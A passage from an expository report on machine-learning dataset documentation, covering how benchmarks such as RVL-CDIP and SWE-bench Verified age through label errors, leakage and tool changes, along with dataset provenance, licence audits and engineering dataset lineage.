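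An experiment that gives people a datasheet also can't show whether they would look for one. *Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (2025) recorded eight people's screens as they searched for datasets with tools they chose themselves. A similar study could leave the documentation where users would normally find it and record who opens it and for how long.

Testing the benefit to dataset makers would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to read the datasheet questions before collecting data and others to read them only afterwards. Independent checkers would count the faults in each dataset. The teams would log the hours they spent on documentation and, over the following year, on answering users' questions.

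## How a dataset's age affects its reuse

Dataset makers usually write documentation once, at release, but other researchers may keep using the data for decades. The data can become a worse test over that time even if the files don't change.

### Four ways a dataset ages

The world can change after a dataset is collected. A set of office documents from the 1980s has no printed web pages or digital invoices, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model could sort a company's post today.

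Labels can also turn out to be wrong. Most of these errors are there from the start, but they matter more as models improve. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 70% is probably still better than one that scores 50%, but the errors could easily decide which of two models scoring 93% and 94% ranks higher.

Test answers can leak into training data. Sometimes a dataset's makers unknowingly put near-identical examples in both the training and test sets. In other cases, somebody posts the test online, and the developers of a language model later collect that page when they gather training data from the web.

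Measuring tools also improve. A newer solver may compute a different drag for the same car, and newer text-recognition software may extract different text from the same scanned page. Scores from before and after the change are then hard to compare.

| How the dataset ages | What a datasheet could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | When the makers collected the data, and when the data first came into being | How much has changed since |
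| Labels prove wrong | How the makers checked the labels, and the errors they knew about | Errors that people find later, unless someone updates the list |
| Test answers leak | Duplicates across the split, if the makers looked for them | Copies that reach the web after release |
| Measuring tools improve | The tools and versions the makers used | The results a newer tool would give |

A datasheet helps most when the world has changed since the data were collected, because a recorded collection date stays true. The template's questions about time cover this well, although few datasets in the audit of four repositories had a documented collection period. Errors and leaks tend to be reported later, often by outsiders, and users learn about them only if somebody still maintains the datasheet.

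### How research concentrates on a few datasets

A dataset's age would matter less if researchers moved quickly to new datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers chose, using a June 2021 download of Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets. They analysed about 49,000 uses of 2,063 datasets in 133 tasks, such as image generation and face recognition.

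For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets and researchers have used dataset *i* a total of *x<sub>i</sub>* times, the coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when researchers working on a task use all the datasets equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. A task with 68 uses of one dataset and eight uses of each of four others has a coefficient of 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language processing.

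Researchers were still making new datasets, but they used established ones more, often borrowing them from other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, borrowed datasets made up at least 57.8% of use. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset made for image generation. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Two datasets were still among the leading ones for face recognition after their makers had withdrawn them.

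A high Gini coefficient doesn't prove that the most-used dataset is old, since a field could also concentrate on a new one. The catalogue has gaps because it relies on volunteers and on automatic searches for dataset names. Koch and colleagues left out datasets that only their makers had used, so the true concentration was probably higher than they measured.

Newer counts cover single fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers on data about students and found that 116 of their 172 datasets, or 67.4%, came from earlier publications. A prize for good datasets did not guarantee reuse. Other papers used two of the winners six times each, while another appeared only once. *LAND* (2026) reports that researchers in neuromorphic engineering, which builds chips and sensors modelled on the nervous system, cite about 14 datasets for every new one released.

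Document classification is a more extreme case. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP, a 2015 benchmark of scanned pages. Of these, 23 tested classification only on RVL-CDIP, and another six added only data from the same archive. These figures show that a field can still depend on a single old dataset, but not whether concentration across machine learning has kept rising since 2020.

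### Mismatched dates in training and test text

Researchers can use language models to measure the effect of a changing world, because much of the models' training text has a date. Developers pretrain a model on a huge collection of general text, then often fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made four versions of C4, a large collection of web text, with scraping cutoffs of 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then took five datasets of news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, split by year, fine-tuned each model separately on every available year, and tested each fine-tuned model on every year.

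A one-year gap between fine-tuning and test data lowered performance by an average of 2.8 points. A one-year gap between pretraining and test data lowered it by 0.4 points, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test data. If that yearly loss stayed constant, it would reach about two points over five years, which is enough to change the ranking of many models.

Models did worse when the test was either older or newer than their training text. Models trained on text up to 2022 did worse than older models on test questions from Barack Obama's presidency, so an old benchmark can make a new model look worse than it is. The loss was steeper when the test was newer than the model. This may be because the 2022 version of C4 presumably still contained many old pages, which would have helped the newer models on old tests.

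These models were much smaller than those of 2026. In an even smaller model, with 20 million parameters, Longpre and colleagues found almost no loss from the age of the pretraining text. Since the effect grew with model size, it may persist in today's models. A later project, *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained models with 6 billion parameters on web snapshots in date order, instead of shuffling the text as developers usually do. Its team wrote more than 7,000 questions to test whether models connect facts with the right period.

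### Stated and effective cutoff dates

Developers often publish a cutoff date for a language model, after which they collected no more training text. This date is one of the few pieces of documentation that ordinary users see, and it is easy to misread. A model with a 2023 cutoff may have learned mostly from a 2019 version of a page that has since changed.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call the version of a source that best matches a model its effective cutoff for that source. Their method doesn't require access to the training data. For Wikipedia it works as follows:

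1. Collect a version of each of 5,000 heavily edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Run the model on the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each version and calculate its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
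5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token *w<sub>i</sub>* after seeing those before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Models usually have lower perplexity on text they saw in training, so a dip in March 2020 suggests that they learned from articles as they stood that month. The dip can be shallow, and Cheng and colleagues recommend reading the result as a range of likely dates.

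The method worked well on models whose training data was known. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were all trained on a collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training collections. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain plenty of old text. The programs developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. One collection excluded Wikipedia's website but still contained its articles, because other sites had copied them.

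The method has become harder to apply because it needs token probabilities. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that most models available only through a company's online service don't provide these. It instead proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions. If the answers are all identical, the model may have memorised the solution, though an easy problem could produce the same result.

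Someone who wants tax advice needs a model's effective cutoff, which shows which version of the rules the model probably knows best. Someone who wants an uncontaminated test should use the stated cutoff, because even one late copy of the answers could spoil the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing programming models on tasks from after the models' cutoff.

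### RVL-CDIP: four kinds of ageing in one benchmark

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 page images in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and CVs. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and date from roughly the 1950s to 2006. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, which would normally mean the problem was nearly solved.

In October 2026, Larson and Leach published an audit in which seven student volunteers checked all 400,000 labels over about two years. They judged 10.5% to be wrong, with rates from 1.5% for CVs to 31.3% for letters. A model can score 98.8% against such labels only by learning some of the mistakes. On test pages whose labels had been corrected, the model LayoutLMv3 gave the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%.

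The benchmark's makers had never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, based on what each category contained. Some of the 10.5% is therefore a matter of judgment, particularly where letters are hard to tell from memos. A datasheet defining each label could have settled many of these cases in 2015.

The audit also found that at least 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Larson and Leach count two copies of one form as near-duplicates even if people filled them in differently, because the layout reveals the type of document. On the remaining test pages, models trained on the benchmark scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. Most models that had never trained on it scored about the same or better, which suggests that the duplicates had inflated the trained models' scores. However, some of the large language models in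 this untrained group also dropped by more than two points, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

To test models on newer material, the team collected 1,002 pages that fit RVL-CDIP's categories. Most date from after 2006, and many never existed on paper. Image-only models trained on RVL-CDIP lost about 16 to 28 percentage points of accuracy on these pages. Age can't explain the whole drop, since the new pages also come from other industries and are often cleaner than old scans. Wrong labels were another large cause. Training on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the new pages from 83.7% to 97.2%, mostly because it stopped misclassifying handwriting.

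Many models need the text on the page, but RVL-CDIP supplies only pictures, so researchers have to extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR) software of their choice. Larson and Leach trained the same models on text from two OCR programs, Amazon's Textract and the open-source Tesseract. Scores were 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract, while successive versions of LayoutLM differ by less than one point. Three of the 23 surveyed papers that used OCR didn't name the program they used on RVL-CDIP. A datasheet for the pictures couldn't have recorded the choice of OCR program, so authors need to report it with their results.

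One defect falls outside the four kinds of ageing. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on about 92% of the pages, and similar documents often have similar codes. A classifier that used only the codes was right 69% of the time. Erasing them lowered the score of Donut, a published model, from 95.2% to 84.2%.

Faults in an old dataset can make scores too low as well as too high. After the team corrected the labels and removed the duplicates and codes, the 13 models it retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark. The wrong labels had lowered their scores more than the duplicates and codes had raised them.

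### SWE-bench Verified: a benchmark that aged in 18 months

RVL-CDIP was 11 years old when this audit appeared, but a benchmark can lose its value much faster. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real fault in an open-source Python project. A fix counts as correct if it passes tests taken from the project's own repair. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each task.

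On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected good repairs because they required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

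That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The research group Epoch AI marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty.

The answers had also leaked, because both the faults and their repairs are public and many developers train models on the same projects. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or repairs. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to each model's score.

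*Cross-Context Verification* cites two studies that support the same conclusion. In one, about a third of the successful repairs on SWE-bench involved a solution already present in the task's text or comments. In the other, models recalled file paths from the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI's announcement. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97% in September 2026. If 16% of the tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model should have scored much above 84%. Either newer models had learned or guessed requirements that the descriptions left out, or the reviewers had called too many tasks impossible. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, and that is a good reason not to use it to compare leading models.

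The measuring tools changed in the same period. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold (the program through which a model reads files and runs commands), the test environments and the limit on text. Scores improved significantly on the same tasks. Epoch AI now shows only results from the new version by default, so that readers don't mistake a better scaffold for a better model.

Replacing the benchmark solved the problem only briefly. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. By July 2026, the best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Three months later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks, about 66% of the set.

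Some benchmark makers regularly add new tasks because older ones can leak into training data, but this works only while someone keeps adding them. LiveCodeBench Pro, which draws on programming contests, had new tasks every quarter until its last public set, for July to September 2025. Anyone who wants to test a 2026 model on tasks that haven't leaked now has to apply the benchmark's method to later contests.

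### Bearing and engine data

Engineering also has old benchmarks. Bank and Herber describe Case Western Reserve University's bearing data and NASA's 2008 C-MAPSS data on jet engines as foundational for testing new ways to predict equipment failure. They count predictive maintenance among the "data oases" of engineering and call early-stage design and system architecture "data deserts". Researchers with few alternatives have good reason to keep using the datasets they have.

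The Case Western data are vibration recordings from an electric motor. Researchers deliberately damaged some of its bearings, and a model has to identify the damage from the vibrations. A leak can easily arise when someone prepares these recordings for training. The usual method is to cut each recording into short windows, which often overlap. Suppose that each window shares half its length with the next and that a researcher puts a random 20% of the windows in the test set. A window in the middle of a recording overlaps two others, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

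$$1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$$

For 96% of such test windows, half of the signal is already in the training data. Using windows without overlap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since they still come from the same bearing with the same damage. A model could do well by learning features specific to that bearing and then fail on another one with a similar crack.

A stricter split keeps all the recordings of a bearing in either the training set or the test set, as Labeled Faces in the Wild does with photographs of the same person. But this leaves few examples in each set, because the university damaged only a small number of bearings. How much a leak raises the score depends on the windows and the split, so a result on these data means little unless the paper describes both.

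C-MAPSS simulates engines that wear out over many flights, and the task is to predict how many flights an engine has left. NASA put different engines in the training and test sets, so data from one engine can't leak between them. Researchers can reintroduce this leak if they choose validation data at random from the training set, because flights by one engine then end up in both the training and validation data. NASA also distributes the correct answers for the test engines with the main datasets, so a team could keep adjusting its model until the test score improves, and readers of its paper could not tell.

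### The case for old benchmarks

Old benchmarks let researchers compare a new method with many earlier ones without rerunning them all. Koch and colleagues add that shared datasets spare smaller laboratories the cost of collecting their own, and that most of these laboratories cannot obtain some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. People also need years of using a benchmark to understand its faults, and few researchers would spend two years checking the labels of an obscure dataset.

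A benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still link new results to old ones. *Beyond Passing Tests*, for example, treats SWE-bench Verified as a "legacy anchor" to earlier work. These comparisons require everyone to use the same version, split and tools.

Engineers have a further argument, which is that physics does not go out of date. When a ball rolls over a crack in the fixed outer ring of a bearing, it causes a small shock. The number of shocks per second is

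$$f = \frac{n}{2}\,f_r\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

where *n* is the number of balls, *f<sub>r</sub>* the number of shaft revolutions per second, *d* the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres and φ the angle at which the balls press on the ring. With nine balls, 30 revolutions per second, *d*/*D* = 0.2 and φ = 0, there are 108 shocks per second, whether someone made the recording last week or decades ago.

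This argument is stronger for measurements than for simulations. The formula still holds for real bearings, although a model trained on one old motor may not work on a new machine with different sensors and more background noise. The C-MAPSS labels depend on how wear was simulated in 2008, and a better simulation could give the same engine a different remaining life. Design datasets have the same weakness, because a newer solver may compute a different drag for the same wing.

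A simulated dataset is easier to update than a collection of old letters. Engineers can run the same shapes through a newer solver and replace the labels, as long as the dataset's makers recorded the operating conditions.

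## Provenance: copies, derived datasets and licences

A derived dataset is built by copying, filtering, relabelling or extending an earlier one. An engineer makes one, for example, by running old shapes through a newer solver and publishing the results. Such datasets are common. At least 20 incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild, according to *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Derived datasets save researchers from collecting new data, but each step away from the original makes it harder to trace the data's origin.

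### What goes missing at each step

| Change | What a later user may be unable to recover |
|---|---|
| Copying | The licence, the list of known errors, and any withdrawal notice |
| Filtering | Which examples somebody removed, and why |
| Relabelling | The original labels, and who or what produced the new ones |
| Merging | Which source each example came from, and how the sources differed |

Filtering can remove information that later users need, and the loss is easy to overlook. In the imaginary dataset of 5,000 simulated cars, the solver failed on 400. A second laboratory copies the data and sensibly deletes those 400. Its file contains 4,600 valid designs but no record that the solver failed on 8% of the original sample. If most of the failures were cars with steep rear windows, the file will contain few such cars, but a surrogate model trained on it will still predict their drag.

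Suppose a third laboratory adds 3,000 cars from a different solver and puts all the drag figures in one column. It could correctly state in its datasheet that the dataset has 7,600 cars, two sources and no missing values. A user who read the whole datasheet wouldn't learn about the 400 failures, because the third laboratory never knew about them.

A datasheet for the latest version can't replace the earlier ones, because the people writing it can describe their own work but depend on what others wrote down for everything before that. Gebru and colleagues advise issuing a new datasheet with each version, which works best when one team maintains the dataset throughout.

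AI4Manufacturing's *ED-D08*, a set of 101 engineering tasks on Hugging Face, is a fairly careful copy. Its page explains that the name is an internal code and that the data are a reformatted version of EngDesign, a 2025 benchmark, and links to the original paper, code and data. But the page only refers users to "the upstream source" for the licence, and it doesn't identify which version of EngDesign the copy is based on. If EngDesign's makers correct a task, users of the copy will have to compare the files to find out whether they have the correction.

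### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Two well-known datasets were removed from their official websites in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million pictures of faces. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, made for research on tracking people across cameras. Researchers and journalists had reported that the people in these datasets had not consented, and that companies linked to mass surveillance were using the data.

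To find out what happened afterwards, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited these two datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or a derivative of any of the three. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* also classifies 41 derivatives, including models trained on the data.

In the sampled papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M. All but one of the DukeMTMC uses involved derived datasets, and 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of cropped pictures from the original video. Of the MS-Celeb-1M uses, 11 involved the original, 17 a derived dataset and 26 a model trained on the original. The sample covered a fifth of the papers they had collected, so the totals were probably around 365 for DukeMTMC and 270 for MS-Celeb-1M.

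Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these researchers may have started work before the withdrawals. The withdrawals were also unclear. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website just disappeared. Neither team asked people to stop using the data, whereas the makers of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, asked everyone to delete their copies.

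The licences for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC went offline with the datasets' websites. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M banned redistribution, but Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in a web archive, while the dataset itself was still available from a file-sharing service. Only four of the seven available datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M kept its ban on commercial use, as did only three of 21 code repositories with models trained on the data. All four datasets derived from DukeMTMC kept its ban on commercial use, possibly because its licence required derivatives to keep the same terms, though four is a small sample.

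It was often hard to tell which data a paper had used. Some papers named DukeMTMC but gave the number of people in DukeMTMC-ReID. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues couldn't work out which version the researchers meant. None of the 38 datasets they looked up had a DOI (the permanent identifier that journals give to articles), and three had disappeared.

Removing every copy of a dataset would also have a drawback, because anyone who wants to know what a face recognition system learned may need to see its training data, even if those data should never have been published. Peng and colleagues suggest that makers of riskier datasets consider each access request individually, and an archive could do the same for withdrawn datasets.

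### What licence audits found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, has carried out the best-known audits of dataset licences. The first, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024), traced more than 1,800 text datasets through repositories, websites and papers to their original sources, and compared the licences found with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. The error rate presumably applies only to datasets that showed a licence, since the two figures add up to more than 100%.

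Rondina and colleagues found licence information for 79% of popular datasets in their audit of four repositories. They checked only whether the information was present, so their result is compatible with the later findings, which suggest that a sizeable share of those licences may have been wrong.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, used the audit group's tools to select datasets with an open licence and sources in the public domain.

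In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) conducted a second audit, covering 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. This time they also read the terms of the websites and models the data came from.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content under a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
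| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

For text, the restrictions often come from companies such as OpenAI, which bar customers from using a model's output to build a competitor. Speech and video often come from websites and social media that have their own restrictive terms. A single restricted source puts a dataset's content in the last row. The auditors leave open whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the finished dataset. Even so, the gap between the rows is too wide to treat a dataset's licence as a full account of its restrictions.

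In the group's later work on models, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*) analysed Hugging Face downloads. They found that models with disclosed, available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. For most downloads in 2025, users therefore had no list of datasets whose licences they could check.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues found that only 3.9% of share-alike datasets, whose licences require derivatives to keep the same terms, led to a model with a share-alike licence. The equivalent figure for non-commercial datasets was 20.7%.

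In a later study, *Don't Trust the Label*, the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. They report that 62.3% of the chains include at least one item with no declared licence. Share-alike terms lasted from dataset to application in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), compared with 95.1% for permissive licences, which allow almost any use. One popular language model with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three are share-alike.

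Even permissive licences have conditions, such as passing on the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Of the models trained on datasets that had both the text and the notice, only 27.59% kept the notice.

It is unsettled whether a trained model inherits the terms of its training data, so dropping a dataset's licence label from a model does not necessarily breach the licence. Peng and colleagues quote representatives of two machine-learning frameworks who thought models trained on non-commercial data were generally fine to use but would not give an official answer. The chain studies also cover only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

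*Don't Trust the Label* puts ImageNet among the items with no declared licence, but ImageNet's terms of access permit only non-commercial research and education. The study counts vague labels such as "other" together with blank ones, so some of its "unknown" datasets have clear restrictions that their metadata don't show. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which unlicensed data ended up in a model with a definite licence, so correcting a few dozen pages could fix much of the problem.

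A clear licence is also worthless if its issuer had no right to license the data. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under the permissive MIT licence. The origin of the data mattered far more than the licence in a later US case, where the court held that training on such books was fair use but acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

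### A family tree of engineering datasets

Engineering datasets also descend from one another. MIT DeCoDE Lab's *Engineering Datasets & Benchmarks* lists several that extend earlier collections:

| Earlier dataset | Later dataset | What the later one adds |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet's aircraft shapes | Aircraft Lift and Drag, 4,045 aircraft | Lift and drag values |
| BIKED, 4,512 bicycles | FRAMED, 4,500 bicycle frames | Ten performance measures from structural simulation |
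| BIKED | BIKED++, 1.4 million bicycles | Far more designs, each with an image and parameters |
| DeepCAD | GenCAD-Code, over 163,000 pairs | Pictures of parts, each paired with code that draws the part |

The aircraft branch took shapes that had no performance labels and made them useful to engineers. Picard and colleagues count 4,043 aircraft in ShapeNet, two fewer than the derived dataset contains. The two counts may come from different versions of ShapeNet, but a user would need the records of both datasets to be sure.

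The bicycle branch shows more clearly which facts stay behind. BIKED holds bicycles that members of the public designed, with parameters, images and pictures of the separate components. FRAMED concentrates on the frames and adds simulated performance. An engineer who wants to predict a frame's strength needs two sets of facts:

- From FRAMED: the material, the loads, the solver and its settings, and any frames that failed to simulate.
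- From BIKED: who designed the bicycles, when, for what kind of riding, and how the makers chose which designs to keep.

The first set explains the labels, but the second also matters because it determines which frames the model will work on. If the original designers were mostly enthusiasts who drew racing bicycles, a model trained on FRAMED might do badly on a cargo bicycle, even if the simulations were accurate.

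BIKED++ has about 310 designs for every one in BIKED. Software must have generated nearly all of them, so a user needs to know how it set the parameters. If it imitated the designs in BIKED, BIKED++ would have the same gaps, and its size would make them harder to notice.

### Combining the car datasets

Several public datasets of simulated cars look like natural candidates for merging, but their licences differ.

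| Dataset | Public licence | Commercial use | Publishing an adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML and AhmedML | CC BY-SA | Allowed | Under the same or a compatible licence |
| DrivAerNet++ | CC BY-NC | Needs a separate licence from MIT | For non-commercial use only |
| DrivAerStar | CC BY-NC-SA | Not allowed | Under the same or a compatible licence |

In these Creative Commons licences, BY requires users to credit the makers, NC forbids commercial use, and SA (share-alike) requires any published adaptation to carry the same terms. If someone blends DrivAerML and DrivAerStar into one new table, the first licence requires that the public be free to use the table commercially, while the second forbids it, so nobody can publish the table without special permission. They can instead publish a script that downloads the two datasets and joins them on the user's own computer, or distribute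 the datasets unaltered, side by side, each with its own licence.

DrivAerNet++ and DrivAerStar are easier to combine, because a merged version under DrivAerStar's licence should satisfy both licences. However, a company that wanted to sell the result could not use the merged version.

The main difference for a car maker is that the share-alike condition applies only to publishing, while the non-commercial condition applies to any use. The company could train a surrogate model on DrivAerML for its own designers without having to share it. Training the same model on DrivAerStar would probably breach the licence, even if the company never released the model. It is less clear whether the company could sell a model trained on DrivAerML under its own terms, since a court might treat the model as an adaptation that must also be share-alike. A commercial licence from MIT would allow the company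 to use DrivAerNet++ commercially, but wouldn't cover any other data combined with it.

Merging datasets also causes technical problems. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) report in *DrivAerStar* that their own dataset differs from wind-tunnel measurements by 1.04%, compared with up to 5% for DrivAerNet++ and up to 6.5% for DrivAerML. They have an interest in the comparison, but the datasets clearly differ, and only DrivAerStar of the three models airflow through the engine compartment. A surrogate model trained on a merged table could learn to recognise each dataset's style of car and reproduce that dataset's errors. A column giving each row's source would at least let users check for this.

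The three datasets are also not fully independent, because all are based on DrivAer, a reference car that researchers share. DrivAerML consists of 500 variants of one version of DrivAer, and DrivAerStar includes the same version among its three base shapes. According to *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on DrivAerNet++, the cars in that dataset come from eight base shapes. DrivAerML is therefore a weaker test of a model trained on DrivAerStar than an unrelated car would be.

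Some of the information a user needs is in neither the original dataset nor its paper. DrivAerML had no recommended split, so *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (Tangsali, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) proposed one in its code. The split keeps a tenth of the cars for validation, and a fifth of those come from the two extremes of drag so that some unusual designs are included. Anyone who downloads only the dataset will miss this split, and their scores won't be comparable with those of people who used it.

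A model's training history can also affect a comparison. AB-UPT, the most accurate model in CarBench, had an error of 0.1358 when Elrefaie and colleagues used a copy already trained by its developers. When they trained it themselves from scratch on DrivAerNet++ alone, the error was 0.1539, which would have put it third. They mark the difference in their results, so readers can tell that the model's advantage came at least partly from its training.

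### Identifiers, hashes and lineage records

A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, would have solved part of the DukeMTMC problem. It leads to a page that can stay online after the data have been removed and show the licence and a clear withdrawal notice. But someone who gets a copy from a file-sharing service may never see that page.

A version hash, like the checksums in a Croissant record, identifies the files themselves, so changing a single drag value produces a completely different hash. If authors publish the hash with their results, readers can confirm that they have exactly the same data. A mismatch is much less informative, because saving the same table in another format also changes the hash, and the hash of a cropped picture doesn't resemble that of the original. Hashes can therefore find exact copies but not derived datasets.

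Users of a derived dataset need a lineage record, which lists each parent dataset, its version and what the makers did to it. Croissant can now store this information. The software industry keeps similar lists of components and licences, called bills of materials, and two of the main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are being extended to datasets and models. Programs can use such records to trace lineage and check licences. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used Hugging Face's data on parent models to draw family trees for a collection of 1.86 million models. The Queen's University team built a prototype that compares the licences along a chain, and it found a compatible alternative for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications.

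The weakness of lineage records is that every maker in the chain has to supply one. If a share *p* of makers record their parent dataset, and they do so independently, the chance of tracing a dataset back through *k* steps is

$$P = p^k$$

If *p* is 80%, a user could trace only 51% of datasets back through three steps. The real share is probably much lower, judging by how few authors fill in simpler fields. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, of 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, 12.9% have a task listed and 10.2% a language. All of them have a creation date, which the site records automatically.

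That is a good argument for recording lineage automatically too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a tool, MLflow2PROV, that extracts lineage from software researchers already use to manage experiments. The paper also proposes cryptographic proofs that a model's developers trained it on the data they declared. Neither method would have exposed the invalid licence on Books3, because a program can accurately record that a file came with an MIT licence without detecting that the licence was invalid.

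Simulated designs have an advantage here because their makers can publish the script for each step along with the hash of the parent dataset. Anyone could then rerun a filter and check that the result matches the published file. Rerunning the solver is less exact, since the same program can give slightly different final digits on different computers. The hashes would then differ without any error, so the makers should also state how large a difference in drag still counts as a match.

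## The DATED guidelines and their compressor experiment

The DATED guidelines cover which designs to simulate for a dataset and how to label them, decisions that have to be made before there is any data to document. Picard and colleagues presented the guidelines at an American Society of Mechanical Engineers conference in Boston in August 2023 and tried them out on 22 million simulated compressors.

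Collections of real designs are usually small, and Picard and colleagues point out that they are also unevenly distributed. Companies keep refining designs that work, so the results resemble one another and cover only a few parts of the design space. Generating more data doesn't necessarily fix this. The synthetic dataset LINKS has 100 million mechanical linkages, but most of the curves they trace are arcs and circles, which have few practical uses. A much smaller dataset, of 300 ship hulls, consists entirely of variants of one hull.

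### Choosing the parameters

According to Picard and colleagues, a dataset's features should be:

- Compatible: they work with existing data and with the programs that will simulate the designs.
- Complete: they capture every characteristic of a design that matters.
- Compact: they don't repeat information, which also speeds up processing.
- General: other people can reuse the data for other tasks.

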